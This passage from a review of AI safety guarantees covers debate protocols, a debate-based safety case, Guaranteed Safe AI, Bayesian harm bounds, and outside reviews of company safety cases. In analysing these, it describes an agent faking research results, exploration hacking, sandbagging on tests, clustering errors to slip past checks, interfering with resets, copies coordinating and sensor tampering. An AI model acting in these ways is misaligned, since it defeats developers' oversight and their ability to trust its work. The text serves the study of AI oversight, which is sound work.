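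- An honest prover can secure a minimum average score against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable.
- For every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power, that makes the prover's average score fall as its share of wrong answers rises. This part does not need stability.

Together they imply that the prover is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions if each of the honest prover's two conditions fails for at most 1% of questions and training gets close enough to equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

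Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Their protocol allows the estimator to have low confidence in both a long honest argument and an obfuscated one, so the dishonest prover gains nothing, but the honest prover may go unrewarded too. It does not solve Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling the two arguments apart.

One way to make an argument stable is to take a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, as in the drug example. This adds the assumption that the pieces are independent, which does matter for safety and which the protocol does not check. If all five trials used the same faulty measuring device, a majority of them would be no more reliable than a single trial.

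The second part of the theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The estimator's possible size also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few pieces at a time.

A corrected version appeared in July 2026, with a footnote explaining that the main theorem in the first version contained an error. For about a year, a table of assumptions would have listed stability based on a faulty proof, much as an earlier table would have relied on Rompel's.

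### Two theorems from 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge has to read very little of a debate. For a calculation with a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate he means and three more for its output and two inputs. But the result again assumes, as in 2018, that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

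In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected to two other assumptions: that the two systems have equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system proves to the judge that it has carried out a computation correctly, and the judge spot-checks the human judgements that the computation used. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of those judgements are wrong. In the fastest version, the number of spot checks needed is inversely proportional to that share and does not depend on the length of the computation.

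Another of their protocols doesn't assume robustness, but it does assume that the source of the judgements has a simple algebraic form, which fits a database better than a person. Some such condition is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation that depends on outside judgements.

| Version | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Compared with earlier versions |
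|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Debate gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE | Unlimited computing power, optimal play, a judge who gets the last check right | First version |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | The honest side wins most debates, and the judge checks one step | The honest side can write out an argument that people could check in full; the result is not too sensitive to shifts in human judgement | Needs much less computing power, but covers fewer problems |
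| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 (corrected 2026) | Near equilibrium, the prover is rarely wrong | The prover can answer every subclaim; its arguments are stable; training gets close to equilibrium | Different: nobody writes out the full argument, but it has to be stable |
| Debate with few queries, February 2026 | As in 2018, and the judge reads only a few bits | As in 2018 | Same assumptions, stronger guarantee |
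| Single prover, July 2026 | One system can prove its answer, and the judge makes few checks | A small share of wrong judgements cannot change the result, or the judgements have a simple algebraic form | Incomparable: no rival needed, but a new condition on the problem |

No row shows the assumptions becoming weaker while the guarantee stayed the same. The only improvement that made nothing else worse came in February 2026, and it strengthened the guarantee. The sequence was still progress, because the 2018 theorem relied on an assumption that is false for every real system, while the later conditions may be true for some.

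The three later conditions, the limit K, stability and robustness, all require that the answer not depend on a few judgements, though each defines this differently. The 2018 theorem did not need one because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find a single mistake anywhere. Researchers could therefore look for important questions that fail all three conditions. Long mathematical proofs are an obvious candidate, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean and leaving less exact ones to debate.

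None of the debate theorems assumes ETH or SETH, so the refutation of those hypotheses in October 2026 did not affect them. Two of the protocols by Chen and colleagues use cryptographic tools and are secure only against a cheating system that runs in polynomial time, so a table would also have to link their rows to hardness assumptions.

### From a theorem to a safety case

Even a theorem with realistic assumptions would be only part of an argument that a particular AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to write down the rest of the argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, with prover-estimator debate in mind. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

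The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company keeps the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The company sends in a question, lets the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, takes out something like a research paper, and resets the datacentre. The argument that this is safe enough has four key claims.

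| Claim | Support in the sketch | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that efficient good players exist; signs that further training brings little improvement | Whether training finds those players; whether the agent holds back |
| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | A proof that obfuscated arguments don't pay; tests of human judges | Stability; consistent human errors |
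| The error rate stays low during deployment | Debates about the agent's work continue, and the company keeps retraining it | Whether the company retrains it often enough |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | The isolated datacentre, the resets and repeated checks of each paper | How few bad actions sabotage would take; whether separate runs can coordinate |

The debate theorems support parts of the first two claims and are unrelated to the last two. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for some steps blank, including stability, and say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They wrote the sketch to identify research problems, and a reader can see from the blanks which missing result would help most.

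The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what an agent tries, so an agent could avoid certain good moves to keep from learning them. For example, it might never use a counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The two sides would then appear to have reached equilibrium although better strategies existed. The sketch requires evidence that the agent is not passing up large rewards in this way, but leaves open how to get such evidence. It suggests several ideas, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's score hardly falls, that is evidence that she was not holding back. The sketch calls it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium.

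For the second claim, the sketch compares the debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each. No company could afford to run this process. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the process, but the process might be wrong. For instance, an argument could use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who saw each subclaim separately would not notice. Cross-examination guards against this but prover-estimator debate does not, so the 2025 theorem reopened a problem that Barnes and Christiano had dealt with. A reader could not tell this from the theorem's formal assumptions.

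The process also depends on human judgement. Random mistakes should average out during training, but shared biases would not. At the time of the sketch, experiments had shown that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judges lack, such as a text only the debaters can read. This benefit had not carried over to cases where debaters have little or no extra information, which are closer to an expert system explaining its reasoning.

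*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) contradicts the assumption about human judgement more directly. Its prompts for AI debaters fixed the evidence and conclusion of each turn and set the style of reasoning separately. This lets researchers test whether an argument's presentation sways a judge when its content stays the same. The debate theorems leave out presentation, since their judge is an algorithm or a source of probabilities.

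A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can often win while choosing its statements to convey something unrelated to the question.

The third and fourth claims depend on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. Runs then average ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million will have 30 or more. But the average would also be ten if a third of the runs had 30 bad actions and the rest had none, and an agent trying to do harm would concentrate its errors this way. The limit on bad actions therefore has to hold within each run. The prover-estimator theorem gives only an average over questions, so the company would need other evidence that errors do not cluster.

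The resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that this could fail if the agent interferes with the resets, or if copies of the same system coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions than the company calculated.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for treating them mainly as a justification for a system that developers have already built. In established practice, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism partly applies to the debate sketch, which includes retraining during use but does not specify who would reopen the argument if, for example, new experiments showed that judges share a bias.

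The sketch applies only where a few errors cannot do great harm. According to the paper, this will probably not be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems, the third and fourth claims would both fail, because a single bad action could do great harm and retraining would come too late to prevent it.

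## Guaranteed Safe AI and Bayesian harm bounds

The debate safety case covers only settings where a few bad actions cannot do great harm. Where a single action could be disastrous, a developer could instead check every action before it takes effect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for such checks. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
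- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification is to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence it accepts, the system has to show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

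In the notation of Li and colleagues, the world model is *m*, and the verifier establishes the abstract guarantee Ĝ. Applying Ĝ to the real machine requires an assumption A. Much of A is in the definition of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, which requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

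Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone needs strong assumptions too. If a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low, but only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Levels of safety

The framework grades methods for building each part by how much safety they would give "if successfully implemented". The table shows three levels from each scale.

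| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no explicit model | 3: human experts have fully audited the model | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

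Few of the steps on these scales make an assumption logically weaker, although the scales resemble a ranking of assumption sets. The step from level 4 to level 5 for world models does, because level 4 relies on the known laws of physics and level 5 assumes nothing about the world. However, the weaker assumption usually comes with a narrower guarantee, since few useful properties hold in every possible world. For example, a proof can show that a program never outputs a sequence on a banned list, whatever happens outside the computer, but it can't show without assumptions about the world that the program's outputs never make anyone ill.

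Other steps add evidence without making the assumption logically weaker. At level 1 the world model is a simulator that nobody can interpret, and at level 3 it is a model that experts have audited. Both levels assume that the model is accurate. This assumption is better supported at level 3, but an uninterpretable simulator might be accurate where an audited model is wrong.

Moving up the specification scale mostly changes what is guaranteed. A level 3 specification might limit a robot's speed, while a level 7 specification would cover everything people care about. The phrase "if successfully implemented" leaves out the chance of a mistake. A developer who attempted level 7 and got it wrong could end up with a more dangerous system than one who wrote a correct speed limit.

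### What the guarantee assumes

A guarantee of this kind needs assumptions about all three parts and about how the developer connects them to the world.

| Part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| World model | What really happens is always among the outcomes the model allows; the data about the starting state are good enough; the model stays valid after the AI has changed the world |
| Specification | Every outcome it permits is acceptable, even when a capable AI is searching for loopholes |
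| Verifier | It accepts only valid proofs, and the proof describes the machine actually in use |
| Deployment | No output bypasses the check; if the model turns out to be wrong, a backup system can take over safely |

A world model can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that an AI proven to meet its specification within the model will also meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same period would require an ε of about 0.001%.

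Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, discusses guarantees over shorter time horizons in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In one design, the verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. If that check fails, the backup takes over at once. Each proof becomes easier, but a system that runs for 1,000 steps still relies on the model at every step. The design also assumes that the backup controller works.

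### The dispute over world models

Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to symbols and that no engineered system has a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out design errors in the computer's logic but did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself.

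Dickson's main example is a new virus. To predict precisely what it would do to a person, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biology required to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

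Ammann replied that a world model has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A verifier could check whether any of the virus's proteins might interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. It would reject every sequence for which it couldn't rule this out. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

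This is much easier than simulating a body, but the guarantee is also narrower. It covers infection through the cell surface but not DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells, which Dickson had also mentioned. A model that leaves out a route to harm cannot overestimate the risk from that route. The seL4 confidentiality proof has the same limit because it covers only the leaks that its hardware model can represent.

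Steve Omohundro, who also co-authored the framework, gave a different answer in the comments on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. The proof would then require no model of human biology. But the assumption about biology remains, as an assumption that the board's list is right, and people would have to support it with evidence of another kind.

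Omohundro also argued, in a comment on Dickson's post, that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Another reader doubted that anyone could work out from fundamental physics alone how water freezes, without experiments to guide the approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded that perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on the state of the cells it enters.

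The problem exists even when the whole environment is software. One reader imagined a program that sends only ordinary requests to a database server on the internet but triggers an unknown bug there. To prove the program is harmless, its developer would need a model of that server that included the bug.

A critic of Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that useful overestimates of this kind are feasible. The critic also said that monitoring an AI while it runs would be pointless if its makers really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but these guarantees depend on a world model, and a monitor can detect that the model is failing, much as Ruchkin and colleagues' monitors do for machines controlled by neural networks.

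Dalrymple and colleagues also defend the framework by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write a model down, because others can then dispute it. But the argument applies only to what the modellers thought of, and nothing in the database example would have prompted them to include the bug.

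Some of the disagreement is about scope. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, but recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The critic complained that supporters discuss such closed systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but stress the dangers of general AI when explaining why it matters.

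### A bound on the probability of harm

Developers who do not trust any single world model can use many at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of a set of theories is correct. If nobody knows which one, the safe course is to act on the most pessimistic theory's estimate. The method considers only theories that are still plausible given the evidence.

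Their main bound for realistic data is:

P(H = 1 | x, D, τ\*) ≤ the largest value of P(H = 1 | x, D, τ) for any τ in S

The terms mean the following:

- H = 1 means that harm occurs.
- x is the current situation together with the action the AI proposes.
- D is all the observations so far.
- τ is a theory, which gives a probability for every possible sequence of observations and for harm. τ\* is the true theory, the one that generates the data.
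- S is the set of plausible theories.

Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data. Its posterior, its probability after the data, is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that theory. To find S, we rank the theories by posterior. A theory belongs to S if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it, where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α includes more theories.

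The designer also chooses δ, an acceptable chance that the bound fails. If α is less than δ times the prior of τ\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every moment and for every x.

The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. When the data come from that theory, this positive number does not increase on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. With δ = 5%, the true theory's posterior therefore has at least a 95% chance of never falling below one twentieth of its prior. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory is in S, so the largest harm estimate in S is at least as high as the true theory's.

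The guarantee needs these assumptions:

- the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior;
- α is small enough, although nobody knows the true theory's prior;
- the observations really come from the true theory;
- the true theory's probability of harm refers to what people mean by harm;
- the computer calculates the posteriors and harm probabilities correctly.

### An example with three theories

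Suppose an AI controls a pump in a chemical plant and proposes to run it at full speed. There are three theories about the pump's seal. Engineers have made ten independent trial runs at low speed, and a pressure alarm went off in two of them.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of an alarm in each trial | Chance that full speed causes harm | Posterior after the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seal is sound | 50% | 10% | 1% | 46% |
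| The seal is worn | 30% | 20% | 5% | 43% |
| The seal is cracked | 20% | 40% | 30% | 11% |

The seal is in fact cracked. With δ = 10%, α must be below 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so suppose the designers chose 0.01. All three theories are then in S, and the bound is 30%, the cracked-seal estimate. If the plant tolerates a risk of at most 10%, the AI is not allowed to run the pump at full speed. The posterior-weighted average of the three estimates is 6%, which would have permitted full speed.

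The bound can fail through bad luck. If none of the ten trials had set off the alarm, the posterior of the cracked-seal theory would have been 0.6%, too low for S. With a cracked seal, the chance of ten trials without an alarm is also about 0.6%, well within the 10% that δ allows.

Now suppose nobody thought of a cracked seal. The other two theories keep their relative priors, and after the same trials their posteriors are 52% and 48%. The largest harm estimate in S is now 5%, so the AI runs the pump at full speed, even though the true risk is 30%. This does not contradict the theorem. The true theory's prior is zero, so the guarantee would apply only if α were less than zero, and the designers cannot choose such a value.

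More data would not help. After 100 trials with 40 alarms, the posterior of the worn-seal theory would be above 99.999%, because a posterior only compares the theories on the list with each other. A separate test could reveal the problem, since a worn seal would produce 40 or more alarms in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such series. But if cracked and worn seals set off the alarm equally often, no number of alarms would show that a theory was missing.

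Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which the posterior never converges. A coin is fair, but the only two theories with positive prior probability are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

### Independent and dependent data

An earlier theorem in the same paper applies to observations drawn independently from the same distribution.

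| | Independent data | Dependent data |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the data | Independent draws from one distribution | Any sequence from the true theory, including results of the AI's own actions |
| Assumption about the theories | All are different, and the true one has a positive prior | The true one has a positive prior, and α is less than δ times that prior |
| Which theory sets the bound | The one with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | The most pessimistic one in S |
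| When the bound holds | With probability one from some point on, but nobody knows when | At all times, with probability at least 1 − δ |

The second theorem makes a weaker and more realistic assumption about data, since an AI's actions affect what it observes next. But its guarantee is also different, so neither theorem simply improves on the other. The first offers no protection before the unknown point, and the second always leaves some chance of failure.

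Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for dependent data. It is the highest product of any theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the pump example, with all three theories on the list, the bound is 171%, so it doesn't limit the probability of harm.

The better bound can be far too cautious. If there were a million theories with equal priors, δ = 5% would require α to be below 0.00000005, and S might include some very pessimistic theories. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with 1,024 possible theories, all with equal priors. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game.

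The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end. The experiment tested how useful the bound is, but not its hardest assumption, that the true theory is on the list, because the list always included it.

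It is also difficult for the system to learn what counts as harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the sensors record it. The two make identical predictions while the sensors work, so no data from that period can favour the right one. If both have a positive prior and α is small enough, both will probably stay in S. The guardrail can then block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors if tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm.

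### Nayebi's theorems and their readers

Aran Nayebi took a different approach in two papers for the AAAI conference in January 2026. The first is about how much communication alignment requires. N agents, which may be people or AIs, exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε), where ε is the disagreement they tolerate. For agents with limited computing power, the resources needed can also grow exponentially with the number of states the task can be in.

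The first of these bounds holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Assuming such agents makes a lower bound stronger, because a task that is hard for ideal agents is at least as hard for real ones. The same assumption would weaken a safety guarantee, as it did in the original debate theorem.

Nayebi concludes that developers should aim for a small set of values, and proposes corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. The second paper gives an AI five separate goals in order of priority: defer to humans, preserve the off switch, be truthful, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The AI may never sacrifice a higher goal for a lower one. Nayebi proves that, in a mathematical game about an off switch, the best strategy for an AI with these goals is corrigible. The paper also puts an upper bound on how often the AI fails if it learns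 or plans imperfectly.

Readers of Nayebi's summary accepted much of the mathematics but questioned the premises. One argued that an AI with strictly ordered goals would in practice pursue only the first, because some action would almost always slightly improve its chances of achieving that goal. Nayebi answered that the first four goals are tests of the next step and do not depend on predictions about the distant future. The reader agreed that this works in the formal model but thought it would be hard to build an AI that short-sighted about those goals. The exchange narrowed a vague objection to an assumption that researchers could test on a trained model.

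Another reader suggested that an AI might learn most human values from its training text, and developers would then only have to point to them. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies wherever the information comes from. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion words or word fragments contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. Both could be right, because the theorem sets a minimum number of bits but doesn't cover how hard they are to get.

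### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this framework since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

ARIA had also planned to pay for a dedicated team to develop AI for the programme, but it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had expected, and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

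Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*. The plan moves £18 million from training AI to building tools for modelling and proof, and begins with cybersecurity. The thesis also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA dropped the assumption that governments would agree, which nobody had proved or disproved, together with the goal that depended on it.

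The assumption that AI can do much of the proving has gained the most support. The 2026 proofs for 123 software libraries and the xv6 kernel show that AI can now write machine-checked proofs on a very large scale. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the world. The 2026 proofs don't settle that question, because they rely on models of processors and operating systems, which are far simpler than models of people or diseases.

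Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier, so the programme is also developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Another aim is a modelling language that does not require a system to have a finite number of states, or to be either fully predictable or fully random. This would remove some restrictions on what engineers can model, but they would still need evidence that each model is right.

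LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, works on AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Bengio and three of his co-authors on the Bayesian paper list it as an affiliation. The theorem for dependent data drops two of the paper's assumptions, that the observations are independent and that all the theories are different, but it still requires the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues suggest that theories covering only part of the world might remove the need for one complete and correct theory, but they leave this as an open problem.

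They also leave open how to calculate the posteriors, since exact calculation is impractical for realistic sets of theories. They plan to train a neural network to estimate them, which would replace the assumption of correct calculation with one about the network's errors. The simpler result in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper on training a predictor, relies on a similar assumption, that the predictor's answers approach an ideal reasoner's. Small average errors would not be enough for a guardrail, because the AI proposing the actions might learn to find the cases where the network underestimates the risk.

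## AI companies' safety cases and risk reports under outside review

AI companies support safety claims about their most capable models with tests, monitoring and written argument, and do not have the kind of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, including risks from models it has not built yet. A safety case concerns a particular system and use, while a risk report covers a range of the company's models at a given date. Outsiders have scored or reviewed all three kinds of document and found several assumptions that the companies had left unstated or unsupported.

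### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored these frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). One of their 65 criteria is whether a framework clearly outlines its essential assumptions.

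Every criterion uses the same scale. The right-hand column of the table shows the scale applied to an invented framework that relies on a filter to block dangerous requests.

| Score | What the scale requires | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention | The filter will block dangerous requests |
| 10% | A minimal reference | The filter depends on "certain conditions" |
| 25% | Some information, few details | The filter works only if users cannot switch it off |
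| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps | Several conditions, but no way to check them |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps | Several conditions, with checks for most of them |
| 90–100% | Comprehensive or exemplary detail | Every known condition, with a check and a plan for its failure |

Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider", which helps explain why Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios that could lead to catastrophe and earned 41% for risk modelling, the highest on that criterion. DeepMind's framework relies more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other organisations, which also count safety research and documents about individual models, rate DeepMind above Meta.

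Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, for a policy it has since replaced, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would get 54%. The overall score is a weak measure of how well a company states its assumptions, because it averages four equally weighted parts. A criterion that made up a tenth of one part could change the total by at most 2.5 points, so a company could rise in the ranking without stating any assumptions.

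Full marks on the assumptions criterion would show only that the framework states its assumptions in detail. Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could get a high score even if half of its listed assumptions were false. A company could also ignore its own framework. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

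Two other results matter more for finding hidden assumptions. No company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering kinds of risk not yet on its list. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Without a defined limit, readers cannot tell exactly what a company is guaranteeing, so they cannot work out what the guarantee assumes.

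Scoring later versions the same way could show whether companies disclose more over time. Some commitments have already weakened. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeds the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

Scoring also requires judgement. One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others then checked all the scores. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. It also publishes a quotation and the reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so readers who disagree with one can look up the evidence.

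### DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming AI would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) and the stealth of a top human.
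2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument avoids the harder problem of determining the model's aims. It also has some redundancy, because the conclusion follows if the model lacks either ability. But the first step has no such backup. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first step is wrong, and a 10% chance for each ability that the model has it and the tests missed it. If the two tests fail independently, the chance that the argument fails is at most about 6%. If they always fail together, it could be 15%.

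In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using the Assurance 2.0 method. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns. They then wrote their own description of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, looked for counterexamples and wrote three "counter-cases", each arguing that an important part of the safety case was unjustified.

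Much of what they found missing was definitions.

| Left open in the safety case | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What counts as "severe harm" | Nobody can test the main claim without a definition |
| Whether the "AI model" includes tools, long-term memory and guardrails | Tests of the model alone may not apply to the model with tools |
| What "internal deployment" covers | Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android |
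| Whether the case covers scheming combined with human misuse | Other safety documents may not cover the combination either |
| How long the case remains valid, and what would end it | Later versions may have the missing abilities |

When a safety case leaves a term undefined, readers may miss one of its assumptions. If DeepMind tested the model without certain tools that its staff use with it, the argument also depends on the premise that those tools do not make the model much stealthier. Readers can't tell whether the case relies on this premise until DeepMind describes both set-ups.

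The reviewers objected mainly to the first step of the argument. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing AI to employees.

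The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which one bad change passed through ordinary controls without any need for stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

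Only the CrowdStrike example meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. DeepMind could also answer that Google's controls would have caught such a change, but the safety case does not describe those controls in enough detail for an outsider to judge.

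The review rated the tests in the second step as moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in real use, which is the claim the argument needs. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model doing this could fail both sets of tests at once, and the redundancy in the argument would then add little support.

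The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is a harsh test for a research paper. They also praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and weak points. That openness made the review possible, because outsiders could find the premise about employees and look for exceptions to it.

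DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review does not report a reply to its criticisms.

Even if DeepMind supplied every missing definition, developers would still be trying to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these also make an AI more useful. The document that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below a certain warning level, its successors will not become dangerous before the next regular test. Whether this holds depends on how fast models improve between tests, which the company partly controls.

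### Anthropic's reports and their eight claims

In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stated the conditions under which the report's argument would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Readers therefore knew when the argument stopped applying, even though nobody had found a mistake in it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much longer. Its section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, rests on eight claims.

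| Subject | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Alignment | 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| | 3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown is very unlikely |
| | 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| Safeguards | 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
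| | 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| Completeness | 7. The threat modelling is sufficient |
| Deliberate tampering | 8. The risk that someone engineers misalignment on purpose is low |

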